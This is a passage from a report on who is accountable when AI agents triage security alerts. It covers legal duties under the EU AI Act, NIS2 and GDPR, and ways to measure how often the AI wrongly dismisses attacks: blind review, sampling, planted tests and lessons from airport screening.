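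The best-known legal cases against individual chief information security officers (CISOs) concerned what they told others, not missed alerts. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a breach. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the CISO of the software company SolarWinds over public statements about its security, then dropped the case in 2025. A CISO who tells a board or regulator that "an analyst reviews every alert", knowing that each review lasts five seconds, could be taking a greater legal risk than the analyst who does the reviews.

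### Does the law require a person to check?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

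These duties probably don't reach ordinary alert triage. In critical infrastructure, the Act's high-risk category covers only safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Camilotti describes the category too broadly, writing that the Act classifies AI used in critical infrastructure as high-risk.

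A recital guides how courts interpret a law but isn't itself binding, and no court appears to have tested this one. An AI that triages alerts and can also shut down equipment in a power station may not be "solely" for cybersecurity. An AI that is used to detect dishonest employees may fall into a different high-risk category, for systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

The duties also don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, replacing the August 2026 date that Camilotti gives (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, Article 14 will require human confirmation of individual results only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data.

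Official guidance also doesn't require human sign-off. The ICO judged Capita partly against ISO 27001, an international security standard whose guidance calls for dedicated staff to respond to alerts and for procedures to deal promptly with signs of an attack. It cited similar advice about acting promptly from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. None of the passages it cited covers an AI deciding that an alert isn't a sign of an attack.

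NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls for an organisation's executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about the risks of the AI it uses. It also calls for policies that define the roles of the people who oversee that AI. These recommendations support the Splunk executive's proposal, described earlier, to make named leaders responsible.

### What NIS2 asks of directors

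The EU's NIS2 directive goes further than NIST because it makes directors legally responsible for security. It applies to medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, banking and health, and to companies that provide security monitoring for others. Under Article 20, an organisation's management body, normally its board, must approve its security measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training. Each member state must ensure that the management body can be held liable if the organisation breaks the directive's security rules. As a last resort, authorities can ask for the chief executive of an organisation in the most critical group to be temporarily banned from managing it.

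Member states write these rules into their own laws, so a director's liability varies by country. A CISO who doesn't sit on the board isn't automatically covered, and the directive doesn't make first-tier analysts personally liable. No court appears to have decided whether a board fails in its duty of oversight if it approves automatic closing of alerts without seeing any error rates.

The table brings together the six parties and the four ways of answering. It describes EU and UK law unless it names another country.

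| | Regulatory penalty | Compensation claim | Employment discipline | Informal blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Very unlikely, since the duties fall on organisations | Unlikely, since claimants sue the employer | Possible, and seldom made public | Likely if her name is on the ticket |
| Manager | Unlikely unless on the board | Unlikely | Possible, as at Equifax | Possible if the quota comes to light |
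| CISO | Possible if on the board, or in the US for misleading statements | Unlikely for a missed alert alone | Possible | Likely after a large breach |
| Employer | Yes, as at Capita and Interserve | Yes, as at Capita | Not applicable | Likely, from the press and customers |
| Monitoring provider | Possible as a processor or under NIS2 | Possible from the client or the people affected | Its own staff only | Likely from the client |
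| AI vendor | Possible if it handles personal data | Mainly from the customer, within the contract's limits | Its own staff only | Possible, but it can point to the analyst's approval |

Leehealey reported Keven Knight's remark that accountability for security decisions "cannot be transferred" in relation to analysts, but it better describes their employer's legal position. The employer keeps its legal duties when it hires a provider or installs an AI. Analysts have few legal duties of their own to transfer, though they can lose their jobs.

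### When the notification clock starts

Suppose an AI dismisses an alert on Monday. On Friday an analyst reopens it and finds that an intruder copied customers' records. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after becoming aware of a breach of personal data. If the AI's searches on Monday made the company aware, the deadline passed on Thursday.

Friday is the more likely starting point. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. On Monday the evidence was in the AI's search results, but neither the AI nor any person had reached that conclusion.

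The Capita case fits this reading. The ICO dated Capita's awareness of the ransomware attack to 31 March, although Capita's software had raised the alert on 22 March and the SOC had acted on it on 24 March. The ICO fined Capita for poor security, not for late notification. The case isn't a clean test, because the attacker didn't start removing data until 29 March. It also shows that a company is still responsible for investigating an alert slowly, even if the notification period starts later.

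An unread escalation is harder to judge. If the AI had marked the alert as malicious on Monday and nobody opened the ticket until Friday, a regulator could argue that the company's own system had already detected the breach. The company could answer that one AI verdict isn't reasonable certainty, especially if only 9% of the AI's escalations are real intrusions, as in the invented example at the start of the report. No court appears to have settled whether a company can become aware of a breach through software alone.

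Under Australian law, what the company itself has concluded also matters, but the company has a duty to investigate. The pathology company Australian Clinical Labs (ACL) was attacked in 2022. According to Allens, a law firm, ACL relied on an outside consultant's initial assessment and didn't notify anyone, even after the government's cyber security agency told ACL what the agency knew about the incident. Months later, the agency found 86 gigabytes of the stolen data online.

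The Federal Court of Australia declared that ACL had failed to assess properly whether the attack was a notifiable breach. It also found that ACL had concluded by 16 June 2022 at the latest that the attack was notifiable, but failed to report it as soon as practicable. The total penalty was A$5.8 million, the first under Australia's Privacy Act (Dieckmann, Weiss and colleagues, 2025, *Landmark privacy penalty*). ACL had agreed to the orders, so the court didn't hear the points fully argued. Still, a company that relied on an AI's benign verdict despite an outside warning would be in a similar position to ACL.

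An Australian case suggests how an AI's work might start a legal reporting period. Financial firms there must report certain investigations into their own conduct if they last more than 30 days. The pension fund trustee Mercer counted from the day a formal panel reviewed a matter. In June 2026 the Federal Court held that an investigation begins when someone first takes steps to gather information, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Imposes $10.3 Million Penalty On Mercer Superannuation*. An AI agent gathers information within seconds of an alert. No court appears to have decided whether its searches would count as the company's own investigation, and the rule in Mercer's case doesn't apply to data breaches.

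Sign-off makes the company's position slightly worse. If an analyst approved Monday's dismissal with the search results attached, the company can no longer say that the evidence never reached a person. It can still say that she believed the alert was harmless, and that the company therefore didn't know of a breach.

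## Sampling and planted tests instead of a signature on every alert

A SOC can estimate how often its AI dismisses real attacks even if analysts don't approve every alert. Its staff can reinvestigate a sample of dismissals, plant known attacks to see whether the AI dismisses them, or search previously closed alerts after a confirmed intrusion. Vendors more commonly publish how often analysts agree with the AI, which is easier to collect but a poor guide to missed attacks.

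### Why a high agreement rate can mislead

Suppose 3 of 1,000 alerts come from real attacks and an analyst judges them all correctly. Software that dismissed every alert would miss all three attacks but still agree with her on the 997 harmless alerts, or 99.7% of the time. Software that caught all three attacks but wrongly flagged three harmless alerts would have the same agreement rate.

The SOC can see the difference only if it counts the alerts she called malicious separately. On those, the software that dismisses everything matches her verdict 0% of the time, and the software that raises false alarms matches it 100% of the time.

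Stellar Cyber's published agreement rate, from 124 days of customer trials, is also 99.7%. The match is a coincidence, because its software doesn't dismiss everything. It closed 8,047 tickets and escalated 1,875 alerts as real threats, according to Help Net Security. It is unclear which alerts the 99.7% covers.

Help Net Security describes the 8,047 closures as 64% of the software's verdicts, which implies about 12,600 verdicts. In a press release, Stellar Cyber instead applies the 64% to all 138,475 alerts in the trials, which would mean about 88,600 closures. The 1,875 escalations fit the smaller total, since the company puts escalations at 15%, which implies 12,500 verdicts.

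The software may have given verdicts on only about a tenth of the alerts. By default, it automatically analyses only cases with a severity score of 75 or higher, and at most 560 a day, according to Stellar Cyber's product documentation, *Alert Auto Triage*. The trials may have used other settings.

A disagreement rate of 0.3% means about 38 disagreements in 12,600 verdicts, or about 415 in 138,475. If there were only 38, analysts must have upheld at least 98% of the escalations, far more than the 9% that were right in the invented example at the start of the report. The trials may have contained many obvious attacks, or the analysts may have tended to accept what the software told them.

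In the documented workflow, the software classifies alerts before analysts see them, and analysts then confirm or override the verdict. The documentation recommends that analysts prioritize alerts marked as true positives or inconclusive. If every verdict that nobody overrode counted as agreement in the trials, the 99.7% would include dismissals that nobody had read. The press release doesn't explain how agreement was counted and refers readers to a separate document for the method.

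### Scoring the AI against people who saw its answer

Analysts who see the AI's verdict first will approve some of its mistakes, and each approved mistake counts as a correct verdict. Suppose an AI escalates 160 of 200 attacks and dismisses the other 40, so its true recall is 80%. The table shows the recall a SOC would calculate from its own tickets, assuming analysts confirm every correct escalation.

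| Analysts' catch rate | Wrong dismissals reversed | Attacks on record | AI's apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 22 | 182 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 162 | 99% |
| 0 | 0 | 160 | 100% |

The AI looks better when analysts check its work less carefully. Elastic's 92% has this weakness because its analysts saw the AI's verdict before they chose a closure reason. *New Ruxie AI power-up* (Godgart, Hogan and Wright, 2026) describes a similar problem at the monitoring company Expel, where an agent investigates login and cloud alerts in under a minute. Expel's analysts make every final decision, but they start from the agent's findings, and the company then benchmarks the agent against analysts' decisions.

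Blind parallel review avoids the circularity. An analyst and the AI investigate the same alert separately, and someone compares their verdicts. Swimlane's *How AI Can Deliver Clear and Defensible SOC Verdicts* recommends this as a first stage, called shadow mode, before a customer lets the AI close any alerts. Swimlane sells AI agents for this work and reports that it benchmarked its own against about 35,000 human investigations.

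To keep the review blind, the SOC has to hide the AI's summary, its confidence score, and its comments on earlier tickets from the same rule. It should mix dismissed and escalated alerts so that their order doesn't reveal the AI's verdicts. When the reviewer and the AI disagree, a senior analyst can decide between their verdicts without knowing which was the AI's.

Blind reviewers also make mistakes. In Bono's trial, analysts working without AI missed 17% of the attacks that other analysts saw with a wrong AI dismissal. But if the reviewers' verdicts are independent of the AI's, a SOC can estimate how many attacks both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If the AI finds 160 attacks, the analysts find 166 and 133 are on both lists, the estimated total is 160 × 166 ÷ 133, or about 200,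 of which both missed about 7. The estimate will be too low if people and the AI tend to miss the same attacks.

Swimlane would consider closing a type of case automatically if the AI and analysts agree on it at least 98% of the time, and allowing one-click approval if they agree at least 90% of the time. If 3 in 1,000 alerts of some type are attacks, software that dismissed every alert would pass the 98% test. It would be better to require a minimum level of agreement on the alerts that blind reviewers judged malicious.

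### How many dismissals to reopen

Once the AI closes alerts by itself, a SOC can keep checking it by drawing dismissals at random. If a share q of them is wrong, the chance that n random dismissals include no wrong ones is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, that has to equal 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 ÷ q

Reviewers also have to recognise the mistake. If they catch a fraction d of the mistakes they see, they need to review about 3 ÷ (q × d) alerts to find one.

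At the table's assumed rate of 180 reviews a day, the three analysts in the earlier illustration would have seven minutes for each alert and no time for anything else.

| Share of dismissals that are wrong | Reviews needed to include one | Days at 180 a day | Days if reviewers catch 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,200 (single-pass agent) | 3,600 | 20 | 37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 166 | 308 |
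| 1 in 15,900 (AIDA) | 47,600 | 265 | 490 |

The two agents' rates come from the earlier calculation for a base rate of 0.2%, and the 54% catch rate comes from Bono's phishing trial. Blind reviewers might do better, as the analysts without AI did in that trial. But investigating by hand takes about twice as long, so the blind team would need more days in total.

Random sampling can therefore expose a poor agent within weeks, but it is too slow to confirm that an agent is good. If reviewers find no mistakes in n dismissals and would have recognised any, the SOC can be 95% confident that q is below about 3 ÷ n. At a base rate of 0.2%, a q of 1 in 10,000 means that the AI misses about 5% of attack alerts. At a base rate of 0.01%, an AI that dismissed every alert would also have a q of 1 in 10,000. A SOC with that base rate could review 30,000 dismissals, find no mistakes, and only just rule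 out that its AI was missing every attack.

Some SOCs checked samples of their closed alerts before they had AI agents. Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe daily inspections at Expel, based on an industrial standard for accepting or rejecting batches of goods. In their example, which uses invented numbers, inspectors check 20 of about 500 alerts a day and allow up to four defects. At that rate, finding a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 alerts would take about four years. If analysts mishandled 1 alert in 10, a day's work would still pass 96% of the time.

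ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is a current edition of that standard. ISO's *Acceptance sampling procedures by attributes* (2017) covers rarer faults, measured in defects per million items. A wrong-dismissal rate of 1 in 10,000 is 100 per million.

Small samples are more useful for finding faults in how the AI investigates than for finding missed attacks, because such faults are much more common. Expel's inspectors used a check sheet to see whether analysts had followed the right process. They found that analysts investigated AWS alerts in different ways, so the company automated that work. Inspectors reviewing an AI could use the sheet to check whether each search returned anything and covered the right hours. In Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, the common agent designs found no records and dismissed the alert in about 18% of investigations. At that rate,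 a random sample of 20 investigations would have a 98% chance of including at least one of these, even if none of the 20 alerts was an attack.

### Sampling where mistakes matter or are likelier

A SOC can find a mistake sooner by sampling the dismissals most likely to be wrong. Tsegai and colleagues' figures imply that a dismissal after searches that returned nothing was roughly 1.4 to 2.4 times as likely to be wrong as a typical dismissal. If it were twice as likely, a team that sampled only those dismissals would need 83 days instead of 166 to include a mistake, so this is worth doing even though it still takes months.

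The AI's own confidence may be a poor guide to which dismissals to sample. *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, from the security company CrowdStrike, reports that after the company's model reasons through an alert, it nearly always rates its verdict as almost certain to be correct. CrowdStrike therefore trained a separate program to read the model's reasoning and estimate the chance that the verdict is correct. A SOC could also sample the dismissals that would fail AIDA's stricter rule for closing an alert.

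Sampling by asset directs reviews to the dismissals where a mistake could do the most damage, even if mistakes are no more likely there. Suppose 500 of a day's 10,000 dismissals involve administrators' accounts or critical servers. If analysts spread 180 reviews over the whole queue, each dismissal has a 1.8% chance of review. Using all 180 on those 500 raises each one's chance to 36%, 20 times as high.

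The other 9,500 dismissals would then get no review, including any alerts triggered by an attacker who started on an ordinary laptop. A SOC can avoid this by splitting its reviews, for example between 130 of the 500 important alerts and 50 drawn at random from the rest. To estimate the overall error rate, it has to weight the mistakes it finds, because each one among the important alerts represents about 4 mistakes and each one among the rest represents 190. A single mistake found among the ordinary alerts would therefore change the estimate a great deal.

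### How a planted test works

Instead of waiting for a rare mistake to turn up in a sample, a SOC can create attacks and count how many the AI misses. A test could run as follows:

1. A tester carries out a known attack technique under safe conditions, or replays logs from an old attack, so that the monitoring software raises an alert.
2. The tester records the right verdict where neither the AI nor the analysts can see it.
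3. The AI triages the alert. If it closes or proposes to close it, the SOC has found a wrong dismissal.
4. To test reviewers too, the tester gives an attack that the AI recognised a false benign verdict and explanation, as Bono did, and puts the ticket in the queue.
5. The system records whether the analyst reverses the dismissal, then tells her that it was a test.
6. The tester removes the ticket from the case history so that the AI can't use it as a precedent.

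If the AI dismisses 5 of 100 planted attacks, its estimated miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 11%. At a base rate of 0.2%, q is then about 1 in 10,000, and the SOC gets this estimate without doing 30,000 reviews. The estimate depends on the base rate, which the SOC may not know well, and on how closely the tests resemble real attacks. A SOC can plant only the techniques it knows about, so a good result is no evidence that the AI would recognise a new one.

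### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have long tested screeners this way. Threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. The usual rate is 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again without it. If not, staff search the bag.

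The study covered four years of records from one European airport, with about 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. Screeners' scores on those images were compared with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of those tests. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average would have found it about 85% of the time, so the scores predicted performance on real objects.

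But screeners caught a larger share of projected items than of real ones. Likewise, a SOC's analysts who reverse 90% of planted dismissals may reverse a smaller share of real mistaken dismissals. The scores are safer for comparing analysts or months than for estimating the true catch rate.

It is less clear that planted threats make people more watchful, which is one of their purposes. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. The projection rate there was 2.9%, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the low-prevalence effect at a rate of 2%, so planting threats at the airport's rate may leave much of the effect in place.

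Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as planted projections may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that no projection is present. The risk would be greater in a SOC that planted wrong verdicts in 3% of dismissals when only 1 in 10,000 was really wrong. An analyst who assumed that each wrong dismissal she found was a test would be right about 300 times out of 301. She would need instructions to treat every find as real until told otherwise, and the SOC would still need occasional covert tests of the whole response.

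### Searching old closures after an incident

A SOC can use a confirmed intrusion to find alerts that the AI wrongly dismissed. Suppose investigators discover that an intruder used a stolen machine account for six weeks. They can list the addresses, accounts, files and techniques involved, then search every closed alert from that period for matches. If a matching alert came from the intruder and the AI closed it as benign, the dismissal was wrong, and the ticket should show which searches the AI ran. The investigators can then look for the same pattern on machines that nobody yet suspects.

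The SOC should also correct any old tickets that the AI consults. If an analyst approved the dismissal, investigators can compare what she saw with what was in the logs to see whether more time or a different search would have helped.

These searches need records that many SOCs may have deleted. The average breach in the IBM figure quoted earlier took 241 days to find and contain, so a company that keeps logs for 90 days would have lost the evidence from the first few months. It also needs to keep the results of the AI's searches, because running a newer model on the same alert won't show what data the old one retrieved.

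Retrospective searches can't measure the overall miss rate, because they start from intrusions that someone discovered. If the AI dismissed early alerts in 4 of 10 known incidents, its miss rate for those incidents is 40%. But if it dismissed every alert from another intruder, the SOC may never have discovered that intrusion, so the 40% may not include it. Retrospective searches are therefore best for learning how the AI fails and designing new planted tests based on those failures.

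### Recognisable tests, extra work and surveillance

Planted tests lose their value if people can recognise them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged 34% to have a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it appeared in a bag.

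The flaws seem to have affected scores only slightly. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate on projected threats would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

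A SOC's tests could also have giveaways, such as a test machine's name or an attack that always comes on the same day of the week. The airport results suggest planting tests among busy, varied activity, where they are harder to spot. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images once the average score approaches 90%, since a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

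Planted tests add little review time. If they made up 3% of 180 daily reviews, the three analysts would spend about 38 minutes a day on them in total. Building realistic tests takes longer, and someone has to keep replacing them. Even so, a SOC that reviews a sample and plants tests needs far fewer hours than one that properly reviews all 10,000 dismissals.

The surveillance objection is more serious, because airports use the scores against individuals. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their results. Analysts may reasonably fear that results from tests meant to check the AI will be used in their own performance reviews.

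Individual scores on planted tests take a long time to become reliable, which gives a SOC a practical reason not to attach consequences to them. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, meaning that at least 80% of the variation between people's scores reflects real differences. Screeners needed an average of 214 projected images each to reach that level. An analyst who saw about two tests a day would need more than 100 working days, and her skills or the AI could change in the meantime.

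Results for the whole team arrive sooner. If tests made up 3% of 180 reviews a day, the team would complete 100 in about 19 days, enough to estimate its catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. A SOC could publish that figure, keep individual results between the analyst and a trainer, and agree in advance that managers won't use them for discipline. Some staff may still distrust the promise, especially if their manager has broken one before.

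### Who signs for the threshold

When nobody signs for each alert, the engineer or manager who sets the threshold still decides which alerts the AI may close. Elastic advises turning on automatic closing one rule at a time and monitoring missed attacks more closely than the shrinking queue. In its own SOC, Elastic decided to let AI close 12% of cases by itself after breaking down the AI's accuracy by confidence level. If accuracy here means agreement with analysts who had seen the AI's verdicts, as it did for the 92% figure, blind reviews or planted tests would be a sounder basis for the decision.

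The engineer is well placed to propose a threshold, but a manager or security chief should sign for it, because they control the staff and budget for checking it. The document they sign could list the rules it covers, the version of the AI, the measured miss rate and the number of tests used to measure it. It also needs an expiry date, and a new version of the AI should require new tests, since the old results describe a different system.

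A manager who signs off on a threshold can estimate the risk she is accepting, which an analyst approving a single alert can't. If the AI closes 9,800 alerts a day and 1 in 10,000 is wrong, she is accepting about one wrongly dismissed attack alert a day. She can compare that with the cost of more reviews, or exclude alerts about critical servers from automatic closure.

Swimlane argues that automatic closures can be easier to defend than human ones, because the AI records its full reasoning while a hurried analyst may write only "FP – closed". That record helps reconstruct a single decision, but to defend a policy of closing thousands of alerts, a company also needs evidence of how often the AI wrongly dismisses them.

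Even a SOC where an analyst decides every alert may need someone to sign off on the AI's settings. Expel's agent never closes an alert, but it changes alerts' severity, which affects how soon an analyst sees them. If it ranks a real attack too low, the alert could sit unread while the intruder works, as the one at Capita did for other reasons. The SOC can use the same planted tests to measure this delay, by recording how long each planted attack waits before an analyst opens it.

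The person who signs should not choose the tests, because they would have a reason to pick easy ones. A separate team or an outside tester could choose them, and could have the authority to suspend automatic closing for any rule whose miss rate rises above the limit the manager accepted.
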